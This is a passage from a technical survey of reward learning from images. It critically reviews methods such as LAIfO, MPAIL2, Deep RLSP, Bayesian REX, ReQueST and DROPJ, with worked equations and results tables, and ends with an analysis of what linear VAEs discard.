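V-MAIL reused the encoder and the dynamics model, with some further training, but not the old reward. It trained a new discriminator and a new policy on the new demonstrations. The body was also the same in the old and new tasks, so the model had already been trained on most of the motions it needed.

### LAIfO: expert videos without actions

V-MAIL needs the expert's actions, and an ordinary video doesn't contain them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) drops this requirement by giving the discriminator two successive latents, D(z, z′), instead of a latent and an action. Its method, LAIfO, thus rewards the agent for changing the scene the way the expert does. The reward is D instead of log D. Since D is never negative, the agent never gains by ending an episode early.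 With log D, which is never positive, it can.

In LAIfO, a network computes the latent z from a stack of recent frames, without a VAE or decoder. Training applies small random changes to these frames. The network learns only from the errors of the critic, which predicts future reward, and not from those of the policy or discriminator. This is meant to produce a latent that contains what the returns depend on and doesn't favour either the policy or the discriminator in their adversarial game.

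If the true reward depends on states and actions, the loss of performance obeys

|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV(ρ_π(z, z′), ρ_E(z, z′)) + C

The left side is the gap between the expert's expected return and the agent's. R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward in one step, and dividing by 1 − γ extends it to a whole run. D_TV is the total variation distance between the agent's latent transitions and the expert's. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the factor is 200, so if the two distributions differ in 5% of their probability (D_TV = 0.05), this term allows a gap of 10.

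C accounts for the missing actions. It is the same factor multiplied by how much the agent and expert differ, on average, in the actions that produce a given transition. For example, a robot arm can hold still with its motors relaxed or with two motors straining against each other. Both look the same on video, but a true reward that penalises energy use would be different for each. Nobody can compute C from video. C is zero if each transition has only one possible action, and Giammarino and colleagues prove a version without it for true rewards that depend only on how the state changes.

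The bound assumes that the expert and the agent act in the same environment, which excludes most videos of people. It also assumes, as before, that z contains everything the history reveals about the state. A short stack of frames can't provide this when an object has been out of sight for longer than the stack covers.

The experiments cover 13 simulated control tasks, with 100 expert episodes and six runs per task. PatchAIL, the main competitor, applies its discriminator directly to the pixels. Giammarino and colleagues also tested LAIL, a version of LAIfO that receives the expert's actions, against V-MAIL. Average final returns on six of the tasks were:

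| Task | Expert | LAIfO (video only) | PatchAIL (video only) | LAIL (with actions) | V-MAIL (with actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 881 | 873 | 842 | 873 | 512 |
| Walker Walk | 960 | 960 | 955 | 946 | 939 |
| Walker Run | 640 | 618 | 569 | 625 | 516 |
| Cheetah Run | 900 | 773 | 695 | 811 | 539 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 800 | 867 | 764 | 567 |
| Quadruped Run | 950 | 516 | 471 | 697 | 127 |

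LAIfO had the higher average on nine of the 13 tasks and PatchAIL on four, but the difference was often smaller than the spread between runs. LAIfO's advantage was clearer in computing time. On the 11 tasks where the comparison was possible, it reached 75% of the expert's return in 15% to 90% of the time PatchAIL took. It also needed few videos, scoring 612 on Walker Run with one expert episode and 621 with a hundred. Losing the actions lowered performance only slightly on average, which suggests that C was small on these tasks.

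LAIL beat V-MAIL on all 13 tasks, so a variational model is not necessary for adversarial inference from images, at least on clean simulated scenes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latents, because LAIL also has no world model and trains its encoder on the critic's errors instead of on reconstruction. V-MAIL's results also varied widely between runs, for example 539 ± 367 on Cheetah Run, where Rafailov and colleagues had reported near-expert performance. Its averages therefore partly reflect runs in which training failed altogether.

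### Learning on real robots in 2026

In simulation, an agent can practise for millions of frames, but Han and colleagues tried to infer rewards on real robot arms in less than an hour, without pre-trained networks, expert actions or a simulator. Their method, MPAIL2, used 10 or 15 demonstrations per task, which people recorded by steering the robot. The observations were 64 × 64 images from a table camera and a wrist camera, plus readings from the robot's joints and gripper. Only one experiment used images alone, and these came from the table camera.

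MPAIL2 uses a latent dynamics model but has no decoder. The encoder and the dynamics model are trained together to predict the latents of the next few images. The prediction error is measured in latent space, so the loss has no term for reconstructing pixels. The reward r(z, z′) is trained to be high on average on the demonstrations and low on average on everything the robot has done, and a penalty pushes its slope towards 1 at points between the two sets. When the robot acts, a planner generates 512 seven-step plans, scores them with the learned reward and a value estimate, and refines the best ones.

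Each task had three training runs. The table compares MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning, which had access to the expert's actions:

| Task | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, last checkpoint | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Push a block, table camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% |

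The headline success rate of 82% for picking and placing after less than 40 minutes comes from the best checkpoint, which Han and colleagues chose afterwards by measuring the success of the saved versions. A user without such measurements would get results closer to those in the last column for MPAIL2. In that column, MPAIL2 is still clearly better than cloning at picking and placing, level with it on the mug, and worse at pushing.

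The benefit of transfer also depends on whether the best or the last checkpoint is used. When the robot had to pick and place in the opposite direction, starting from the earlier weights gave 94% at the best checkpoint, compared with 53% from scratch. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 47% and 43%. The earlier weights made learning faster but didn't reliably improve the final result.

RLPD, a reinforcement learning method given expert actions and a hand-designed or human-labelled reward, succeeded in 0% of trials on every task. A version of MPAIL2 without the dynamics model and the planner also scored 0% on every task, although it learned its reward from the same demonstrations, so RLPD's failure doesn't show that learned rewards are better than hand-designed ones. With so little practice, the dynamics model probably made the difference. When only the planner was removed, MPAIL2 still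 succeeded in 64% of trials on pushing and 16% on picking and placing.

In a simulated test, the encoder's ambiguity arose during training. Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the errors of the reward and value networks. In four of five runs, the latents of the demonstrations shrank to nearly a single point for part of the training. The reward then no longer distinguished demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the average number of successes fell from 244 to 100. In LAIfO, the critic's errors train the encoder but the discriminator's do not, so the damage in this test may have come from the adversarial reward, though the test added both networks' errors at once.

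Another simulated test compared rewards on outcomes, r(z, z′), with rewards on actions, r(z, a). Late in training, the rank correlation between an episode's reward and its true return was 0.27 for the outcome reward and 0.00 for the action reward. Once the robot moves like the expert, its actions no longer distinguish good episodes from bad ones, but the position of the block still does. Both rewards led to the same success rate.

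On the real robot, episodes had a higher average reward when the block ended up closer to its goal. The sign of this correlation was correct every time after training, but varied by chance in untrained networks with random weights. The size of the correlation is not further evidence that the reward tracks progress, because the untrained networks produced correlations of about the same size. Almost any function of the table image changes when the block moves.

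### Deep RLSP: a reward from a single state

Even without a recording, a scene can contain evidence of what people want. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a room where someone has lived for years, that person has probably been walking around it. Shah and colleagues (2019) based an algorithm on this idea, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It considers every history that could have led to the observed state to infer which reward would make that state likely. Considering every history is feasible only in small grid worlds. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends RLSP to larger problems with a method called Deep RLSP.

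The reward is a weighted sum of learned features, r(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the latent vector of state s and θ holds one weight per latent dimension. The person in the past is assumed to choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. Deep RLSP then looks for the θ that makes the observed state s₀ most likely, and it follows the approximate gradient

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ E_backward[Σ φ(s)] − E_forward[Σ φ(s)]

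To estimate the two sums, the algorithm

1. simulates backwards from s₀ for T steps and adds up the features along the way,
2. starts from the earliest state it reached, simulates forwards for T steps with the best policy for the current θ, and adds up the features again,
3. subtracts the forward sum from the backward sum.

Suppose one feature is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, T is 10, and the current θ favours breaking vases. The vase is intact in s₀, so it is intact in all 11 states of the backward simulation. In the forward simulation, the policy breaks it after the fourth state. The gradient for this feature is therefore 11 − 4 = 7, and its weight goes up. When the forward and backward simulations have the same features on average, the gradient is zero and θ stops changing.

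Simulating backwards takes two more networks. The inverse policy predicts which action the person took before reaching a given state, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state before that action. Both learn from forward simulations, in which the earlier states and actions are known. Errors accumulate with every backward step, so training starts with a horizon of T = 1 and stops at T = 10. Longer horizons, up to 30, gave worse results.

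Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features is meant to limit ambiguity, which is most extreme when there is only one state to learn from. Lindner and colleagues note that a flexible network trained on a single state would probably learn a useless reward, such as 1 for exactly s₀ and 0 for everything else. A reward built from fixed features can't single out one state so easily, but it depends entirely on the features the encoder provides.

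The encoder in these experiments was a VAE with 30 latent dimensions and a KL weight of 0.001. Its inputs were simulator states (joint positions and velocities), not images. The latent vector was longer than the input, so the VAE had no need to compress. The results therefore test whether a reward can be inferred from one state, but not whether an image encoder would preserve enough information to infer it.

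Lindner and colleagues trained policies on the true reward in the MuJoCo physics simulator, took a few states from their behaviour and gave these to Deep RLSP. One comparison method, AverageFeatures, ignores the past and simply rewards similarity to the average latent of the observed states. GAIL received individual transitions, including actions, instead of the full demonstrations it usually gets. With 10 observed states, the average returns over three runs were:

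| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, falls penalised | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

AverageFeatures did as well as Deep RLSP on the hopper and much better on running backwards. The simulator states include velocities, so one state of a running cheetah, unlike a single photograph, shows that it is running and in which direction. On the pendulum, the average of 335 and standard error of 333 are consistent with one successful run and two complete failures. When a fall ended the hopper's episode, Deep RLSP scored only 47 because its policies jumped but often fell.

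Simulating the past helped with behaviour that a single state specifies less directly. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder to learn because a mid-air state fits many different jumps, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to come close to the original. These judgements come from watching videos, because the skills have no true reward to measure.

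For jumping and balancing, the policies learned while Deep RLSP was inferring the reward were better than those Lindner and colleagues optimised for longer on the finished reward. With longer optimisation, the jumping cheetah moved erratically and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or flip. The reward guided weak optimisation well, but it had been trained only against policies with a limited number of updates.

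For images, Lindner and colleagues propose replacing the VAE with a recurrent latent dynamics model, whose memory could supply the velocities that a single image doesn't show. When they tried such a model on the MuJoCo tasks, the inferred reward and the policy worked inside the model but failed in the actual environment.

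## How is a reward learned from human ratings and comparisons?

Demonstrations contain few failures. If nobody in the recordings drops a cup, the recordings don't show how bad that would be. People can provide this information by judging behaviour instead of performing it. In a rating, they assign a number or category to one image or clip, and in a comparison, they choose the better of two clips.

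### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison is about whole clips, but a reward function scores single states. Most methods connect the two with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, giving R_A and R_B, and assumes that a person prefers clip A with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the rewards in clip A add up to 3 and those in clip B to 2. Then

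P(A ≻ B) = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) ≈ 0.73

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, training lowers the rewards in clip A and raises those in clip B.

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't show whether every step's reward includes an extra constant. A constant of 0.01 per step changes none of these probabilities, but it adds 1,000 to the return of an agent that survives for 100,000 steps. Doubling all rewards, however, raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so scaling up the rewards models a person who chooses more consistently.

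### Bayesian REX: sampling many rewards

Many different rewards can fit the same comparisons. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) draw thousands of rewards instead of picking one. The probability of drawing a reward depends on how well it fits the comparisons. They tested this method, Bayesian REX, on five Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of a partly trained agent, hid the score in the images and ranked the recordings by that score. This gave 66 pairwise comparisons per game, none made by a person.

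The encoder turns a stack of four grey 84 × 84 frames into 64 latents, φ(x). Five losses train it at the same time:

- the usual VAE loss
- an inverse dynamics loss, for predicting the action between two successive latents
- a forward dynamics loss, for predicting the next latents from the current ones and the action
- a temporal distance loss, for predicting how many steps separate two moments of a recording
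- a ranking loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons themselves

The losses are meant to complement each other. The movement of the player's figure is nearly enough to predict actions, but predicting temporal distance requires signs of long-term progress. Apart from the VAE decoder, each prediction uses a single layer on top of the latents, which encourages the encoder to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

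The encoder is then frozen, and the reward is such a weighted sum, r(x) = w·φ(x), as in Deep RLSP. The total reward of a recording τ is

Σ w·φ(x) = w·Σ φ(x) = w·Φ_τ

The vector Φ_τ is the sum of all latents in the recording, and it has 64 entries regardless of the recording's length. It doesn't depend on w, so the algorithm runs every frame through the encoder once, stores Φ_τ, and doesn't use the frames again.

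For a given w, the likelihood of the comparisons is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities over all pairs:

P(comparisons | w) = Π exp(w·Φ_better) / (exp(w·Φ_better) + exp(w·Φ_worse))

Suppose there are two latents instead of 64, recording A has Φ = (10, 4), recording B has Φ = (6, 9), and A ranks higher. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give A a return of 9.2 and B a return of 10.8, so the likelihood of this ranking is 0.17. The weights (0.8, 0.6) give returns of 10.4 and 10.2, so the likelihood is 0.55, about three times as high.

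Bayesian REX also needs a prior over the weights, separate from the VAE's prior over latents. This prior treats all weight vectors of length 1 as equally likely, provided they give the lowest-ranked recording a return of at least zero. Fixing the length sets the scale of the reward. The condition on the return is meant to produce rewards that a reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise well, but it also excludes some weights that fit the comparisons. Brown and colleagues argue that it only shifts all returns by a constant, but w·φ(x) has no constant term that could do this.

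To draw samples, the algorithm changes w slightly at random, rescales it to length 1 and computes its probability. It always accepts the new w if it is more probable than the old one, and otherwise accepts it with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. If it rejects the new w, it keeps the old one. Computing the returns for each new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning have to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

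Brown and colleagues then trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable one. T-REX, an earlier method, fits a single reward network to the same comparisons. GAIL can't use rankings, so it received ten recordings about as good as the best of the 12. The average game scores were:

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
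|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both policies beat the best recording in every game, though the margin was small in one case (606 against 600 in Seaquest). GAIL is trained to match its demonstrations, whereas a reward fitted to a ranking can also assign higher reward to behaviour better than anything recorded. The scores are averages over 30 games and don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

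The encoder also had to be trained on the comparisons. When Brown and colleagues trained it without the ranking loss, the policies scored at most 180 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro, though scores in Breakout and Seaquest fell much less. So in two of the five games, latents trained without any information about the task did not support a usable linear reward. The experiment removed only the ranking loss, so it doesn't show how much the VAE loss contributed to the failures.

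### A test for policies that exploit the reward

Thousands of sampled rewards can also be used to check a policy before anyone relies on it. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times, averaged its Φ and computed its return under every sampled w. They looked at the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, the value that 95% of the returns exceed. A high mean with a very low 5th percentile is a warning that the policy's return is much lower under some of the sampled rewards than it is on average.

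They tried this on a policy that does nothing. In some games, a player who does nothing stays alive for a very long time without scoring, so a reward that pays a little for every frame can be exploited this way. For comparison, the table includes the best of four agents that were partly trained on the true score:

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
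| Beam Rider | partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest | partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The test works in Beam Rider, where the policy that does nothing has the higher mean but a very low 5th percentile. In Breakout, the 5th percentile is much lower for the best policy than for the one that does nothing. The best recording scored only 32, so a policy that scores 401 reaches situations that no comparison covers, and the sampled rewards assign them different values. A low 5th percentile can mean that a policy exploits the reward or that it is unusually good.

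The test fails in Seaquest. Under the average reward, the partly trained agent earned 55.8 over about 2,260 frames, while doing nothing earned 2,471.6 over about 100,000 frames. Both rates are about 0.025 per frame, so doing nothing earned more because the run was longer. Even the 5th percentile for doing nothing was high, because nearly all the sampled rewards gave it about as much per frame as playing well.

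Adding more comparisons fixed both problems. In Seaquest, adding one run of the policy that does nothing, ranked below the other recordings, lowered that policy's predicted mean to −322. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one run of each suspicious policy, which raised the 5th percentile to 289 for the good policy and lowered it to −13.5 for the one that does nothing.

Beam Rider is a less obvious case. Over 2,000 frames, a policy trained on the learned reward had a predicted 5th percentile of 38.1 and a true score of 649. A policy trained on the true score had a predicted 5th percentile of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. The test ranked the worse policy higher, and a user who didn't know the true scores couldn't have detected the error from the test's output.

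### ReQueST: labels for imagined behaviour

In Seaquest, somebody had to think of doing nothing before the test could be run or the missing comparison added. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method that searches for such gaps automatically. The method, ReQueST, shows people imagined behaviour that is likely to expose mistakes in the reward:

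1. A random policy collects images and actions, which train a VAE and a recurrent latent dynamics model.
2. The algorithm synthesises a sequence of latents and actions, and the decoder turns it into images.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several classifiers train on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2.

Each category has a fixed reward, and the reward of a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If good, neutral and unsafe have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a step with predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has a reward of 0.3.

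The algorithm makes a separate sequence for each of four criteria:

- Uncertainty: the classifiers disagree as much as possible, so a label is likely to change the reward.
- High predicted reward: if the user labels such a sequence as neutral or unsafe, it has revealed a behaviour that would exploit the reward.
- Low predicted reward: this adds unsafe situations, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.
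- Novelty: the latents are as far as possible from those already labelled.

Optimising any of these criteria without restriction can produce images that make no sense to anyone. ReQueST therefore looks for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where J is one of the four criteria and p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the learned model. Improbable sequences have a very negative log p(τ), so the second term penalises them. A higher λ keeps the sequences more realistic but leaves less freedom to find informative ones. At one extreme, λ = 0, the algorithm may choose each latent freely, even if no action could lead there from the one before. At the other extreme it may choose only the actions, and the dynamics model determines the latents that follow.

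Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on Car Racing, a video game seen from above in 64 × 64 colour images. A simulated user labelled driving onto a new piece of road as good, leaving the road as unsafe and staying on road already covered as neutral. ReQueST learned a better reward than two methods that asked for labels on driving in the game itself, one using a random policy and the other a policy that maximised the current reward. It also did better than labelling random sequences from the same learned model, so the four criteria helped. These results come from learning curves averaged over three runs.

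In Car Racing, ReQueST worked best at the strictest setting, where the dynamics model determined every latent. In a simple navigation task without images, it needed to be free to place the agent anywhere. The agent always started far from a trap during training but close to it in the test, so only invented positions could reveal the trap. Reddy and colleagues suggest that strange images are hard to label and that there was little reason to use them in Car Racing, since training and test situations were alike.

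### Reward sketches in a 3D environment

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment in which real people provided all the data for ReQueST. The agent sees a simulated arena from its own viewpoint and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the task, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors, who were told to avoid the edge, spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the dynamics model was trained on their recordings.

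The feedback took only ten more hours. For each 50-frame clip, a contractor used a mouse to draw a curve showing what the reward should be at each moment, from −1 to 1. These reward sketches were supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and become negative near the edge. The first 500 sketches covered imagined sequences with random actions, and another 200 covered sequences that the algorithm had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

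The dynamics model has latent states, but the decoder turns them into images before this reward model scores them. Only part of the reward was learned from people. An agent that followed the sketches would walk up to an apple and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues added a rule by hand that gives a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This happens when an apple disappears because the agent has eaten it, but a quick turn away from a nearby apple might have the same effect.

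With this reward, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random actions. A standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents, and its only accidents during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Repeating the whole process without the recordings that contained accidents made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

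The agent's performance depended heavily on the type of feedback. When contractors labelled steps as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The reward model had few examples of success, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined sequences showed the agent eating an apple. A sketch also scores every step on the way to an apple.

### DROPJ: driving inside the learned simulator

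ReQueST makes people wait while it optimises the next sequence. In July 2026, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, proposed letting a person produce the clips instead. Their method is called DROPJ, and in Car Racing it works as follows:

1. People drive 600 episodes in the real game, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes. A VAE with 32 latents trains on the images, and a recurrent network with a memory vector h of 256 numbers learns to predict the next latents.
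2. A user drives inside this learned simulator with the arrow keys. The decoder shows each predicted latent as an image, and the user explores freely and leaves the road on purpose. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds are enough.
3. The algorithm cuts these drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them in random pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better.
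4. A reward model r(h, z, a) trains on the answers. Its inputs are the memory, the latent state and the action.
5. In the real game, a planner imagines 15 action sequences, such as "straight on" or "left, then straight", each 15 steps long. It picks the one with the highest summed reward, carries out the first four actions and plans again.

The questions about safety are what Kazantzidis and colleagues call justifications, because they record why one clip is better. They affect the training label μ, the target for the probability that the first clip is better. If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1. If both are safe and the first is better, μ is 0.75. It is 0.5 if the clips are equally good or both unsafe, and 0.25 or 0 when the second clip is the better one. The loss for each pair is

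L = −μ·ln P − (1 − μ)·ln(1 − P)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first clip is better.

This loss is lowest when P equals μ. For a label of 0.75, that happens when the summed rewards differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. For a label of 1, no difference is large enough, so training keeps pushing the two clips' summed rewards further apart. A safety violation can therefore outweigh any ordinary advantage, such as driving faster. A proof by Kazantzidis and colleagues shows only that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly while its predictions are still uncertain, although they present it as proof that reward models trained this way put safety first. Whether the car then drives safely also depends on the clips, the dynamics model and the planner.

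### Cost and driving results

Simulated users aren't reliable for imagined clips, because the game's true reward doesn't apply to them. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore collected all feedback from people. One labeller provided the answers for the main experiments, and a second one repeated the DROPJ questions. To separate the effects of DROPJ's parts, they also tested DROS, which replaces the comparisons with ReQueST's three labels, and DROPe, which keeps the comparisons but drops the safety questions. The time needed for the best model of each method was:

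| Method | Source of clips | Time to produce clips | Answers | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | optimisation | 242 min | 3,675 labels | 102 min |
| DROS | user's driving | 5 min | 2,205 labels | 61 min |
| DROPe | user's driving | 5 min | 500 comparisons | 62 min |
| DROPJ | user's driving | 5 min | 500 comparisons | 66 min |

ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to optimise a single 50-step clip. In total, it took 344 minutes of a person's time, compared with 71 for DROPJ. Training the VAE and the dynamics model added about ten hours of computing for every method. DROPJ's time saving is large even though ReQueST reached its highest return before the full 344 minutes, after 145 minutes of waiting.

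The evidence that the user's driving also produces a better reward is weaker. DROS had higher returns than ReQueST with the same number of labels, but for the best models the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The two spent similar amounts of time on the grass. The user's clips were more diverse, scoring 25.6 compared with 14.4 on a measure of how much the images vary within a clip.

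The return in these tests is 10 points for each new piece of road, minus 1 for each step on the grass or kerb. A standard agent trained on this true reward reached about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass. DROPJ reached 2,086 ± 255 with the second labeller's answers and never touched the grass in ten test drives. With the first labeller's answers, the return was not significantly different. DROPe had a higher return than DROPJ (p = 0.006) but spent more time on the grass (p = 0.02), so the safety questions made the car more careful and slower. All these tests compare ten drives by the best model of each method, so they show that these models differ, but not that the differences would recur if training were repeated.

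Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as completely safe because the agent acts only in the learned simulator. But the recordings used to train that simulator include deliberate driving on the grass. Where real mistakes are too dangerous, the researchers suggest recording milder versions, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

The two labellers reviewed the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them, often because the learned simulator had produced impossible images. When both answered, they disagreed on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe, but on only 2% of the pairs with at least one unsafe clip. DROPJ tolerates disagreement about safe pairs. Randomly changing 60% of those answers lowered its return only slightly, but lowered DROPe's a lot. Wrong answers about unsafe clips are much more harmful. DROPJ's time on the grass was somewhat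 robust to 10% of these answers being wrong, but the method failed above 15%.

The reward also depended on appearance. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to link grey with road and green with grass. The encoder had never seen the new colours either, so the test doesn't show whether the encoder or the reward model failed.

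In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the user also names the most serious problem in each pair: a collision, a pothole or the grass. Each problem has its own weight, which serves as the training label. DROPJ needed 60 imagined drives and 1,500 comparisons, and its return was slightly below 2,000 when all weights were 1. When only the weight for grass was lowered to 0.98, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more often. This small change may matter so much because the training loss for a label of 0.98 is lowest when the summed rewards differ by 3.9, whereas the loss for a label of 1 keeps falling as the difference grows.

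Changing the weight for one type of accident can also affect how often others happen. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

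## What does an encoder trained to reconstruct images leave out?

A learned reward can use only the information its encoder preserves. Nobody can calculate in advance what a VAE built from deep networks will preserve. For a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices, an exact rule gives the minimum amount a feature must change the pixels to be preserved.

### The variance threshold

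Principal component analysis (PCA) splits the variation in a set of images into uncorrelated directions. A direction is a pattern of pixels that change together, and its variance λ measures how much they change. Suppose a lamp covers 4 pixels of a grey image, and each pixel is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. If the lamp is on in half of the images, each pixel has a variance of 0.25, and the lamp's direction has λ = 4 × 0.25 = 1. Now suppose daylight shifts the brightness of a whole 84 × 84 image with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Because 7,056 pixels change together, λ = 7,056 × 0.01 ≈ 71.

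The best linear VAE handles each direction separately, so one direction is enough for the derivation. Let x be an image's coordinate along it, with mean 0 and variance λ. The encoder outputs the mean v·x and adds noise of variance 1. The decoder outputs w·z and assumes that pixels have noise of variance σ². With v = w = 0, the latent is pure noise and the KL penalty is zero. Encoding a little of x changes the loss as follows:

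1. The KL term contains half the squared mean, which averages ½v²λ over the images. The penalty therefore rises by ½βv²λ.
2. The average squared error was λ, and it becomes (1 − wv)²λ + w². For small v, the best w is about vλ, which lowers the error by about v²λ².
3. A Gaussian decoder divides the squared error by 2σ², so the saving is v²λ²/(2σ²).
4. The saving exceeds the penalty if v²λ²/(2σ²) > ½βv²λ, which simplifies to

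λ > βσ²

These steps cover only a small move away from ignoring x, but Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove that if no small move lowers the loss, ignoring x is the best solution overall. If λ is above the threshold, the best decoder weight is w = √(λ − βσ²), and the decoded image reproduces a fraction 1 − βσ²/λ of x. The VAE therefore also shrinks the directions it keeps, and shrinks those with the smallest λ most.

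For β = 1, the rule is older than the VAE. It also holds for probabilistic PCA, a model with the same linear decoder but no encoder, which Tipping and Bishop published in 1999. Fitting this model means choosing the w that makes the observed images most probable. The model gives a direction variance w² + σ², which matches the images' variance λ when w² = λ − σ². If λ is smaller than σ², the noise alone produces more variation in that direction than the images contain, so the best w is 0.

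In posterior collapse, a latent dimension carries no information because its posterior equals the prior. Most researchers had blamed the KL term in the ELBO, which is the VAE objective at β = 1. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, because probabilistic PCA has no KL term, yet its latents collapse at the same threshold. They also prove that the linear VAE's objective has no local optima beyond those of probabilistic PCA.

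### A background and a ball

Set σ² = 1 and β = 1, so the threshold is 1. Suppose the images vary along two directions, a background with λ = 50 and a small ball with λ = 0.5. The best linear VAE then has these values:

| | Background | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Variance λ | 50 | 0.5 |
| Decoder weight w | 7 | 0 |
| Encoder's noise variance | 0.02 | 1 |
| Fraction of x in the decoded image | 98% | 0% |
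| KL penalty | 1.96 nats | 0 |

For the ball, a small move away from zero adds v²/4 to the loss and removes only v²/8. The encoder therefore outputs mean 0 and variance 1 wherever the ball is.

Suppose the latents encode only the background and leave out the ball, which moves independently of it. The intended reward is 1 when the ball is caught and 0 otherwise, but the latents have the same distribution for catches and misses. If half of the labelled images show a catch, the reward function with the smallest squared error gives 0.5 to every image, and further labels don't change this. The agent therefore gets the same reward whether or not it catches the ball. If catches happen to coincide with some background in the labelled images, the learned function will reward that background instead.

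Several design choices affect whether a feature survives. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ² = 1 means noise as large as the difference between black and white. If the same images use values from 0 to 255 and σ² stays at 1, the lamp's λ rises from 1 to 65,025 and the VAE keeps the lamp. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix σ² at 1, so rescaling the pixels can change which features the reward can depend on. A larger β raises the threshold just as a larger σ² does, and a lamp that is rarely lit in the training images has a smaller λ. The number of latents also limits what survives, because a linear VAE with 32 latents keeps at most the 32 directions with the largest variance.

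### From linear to deep networks

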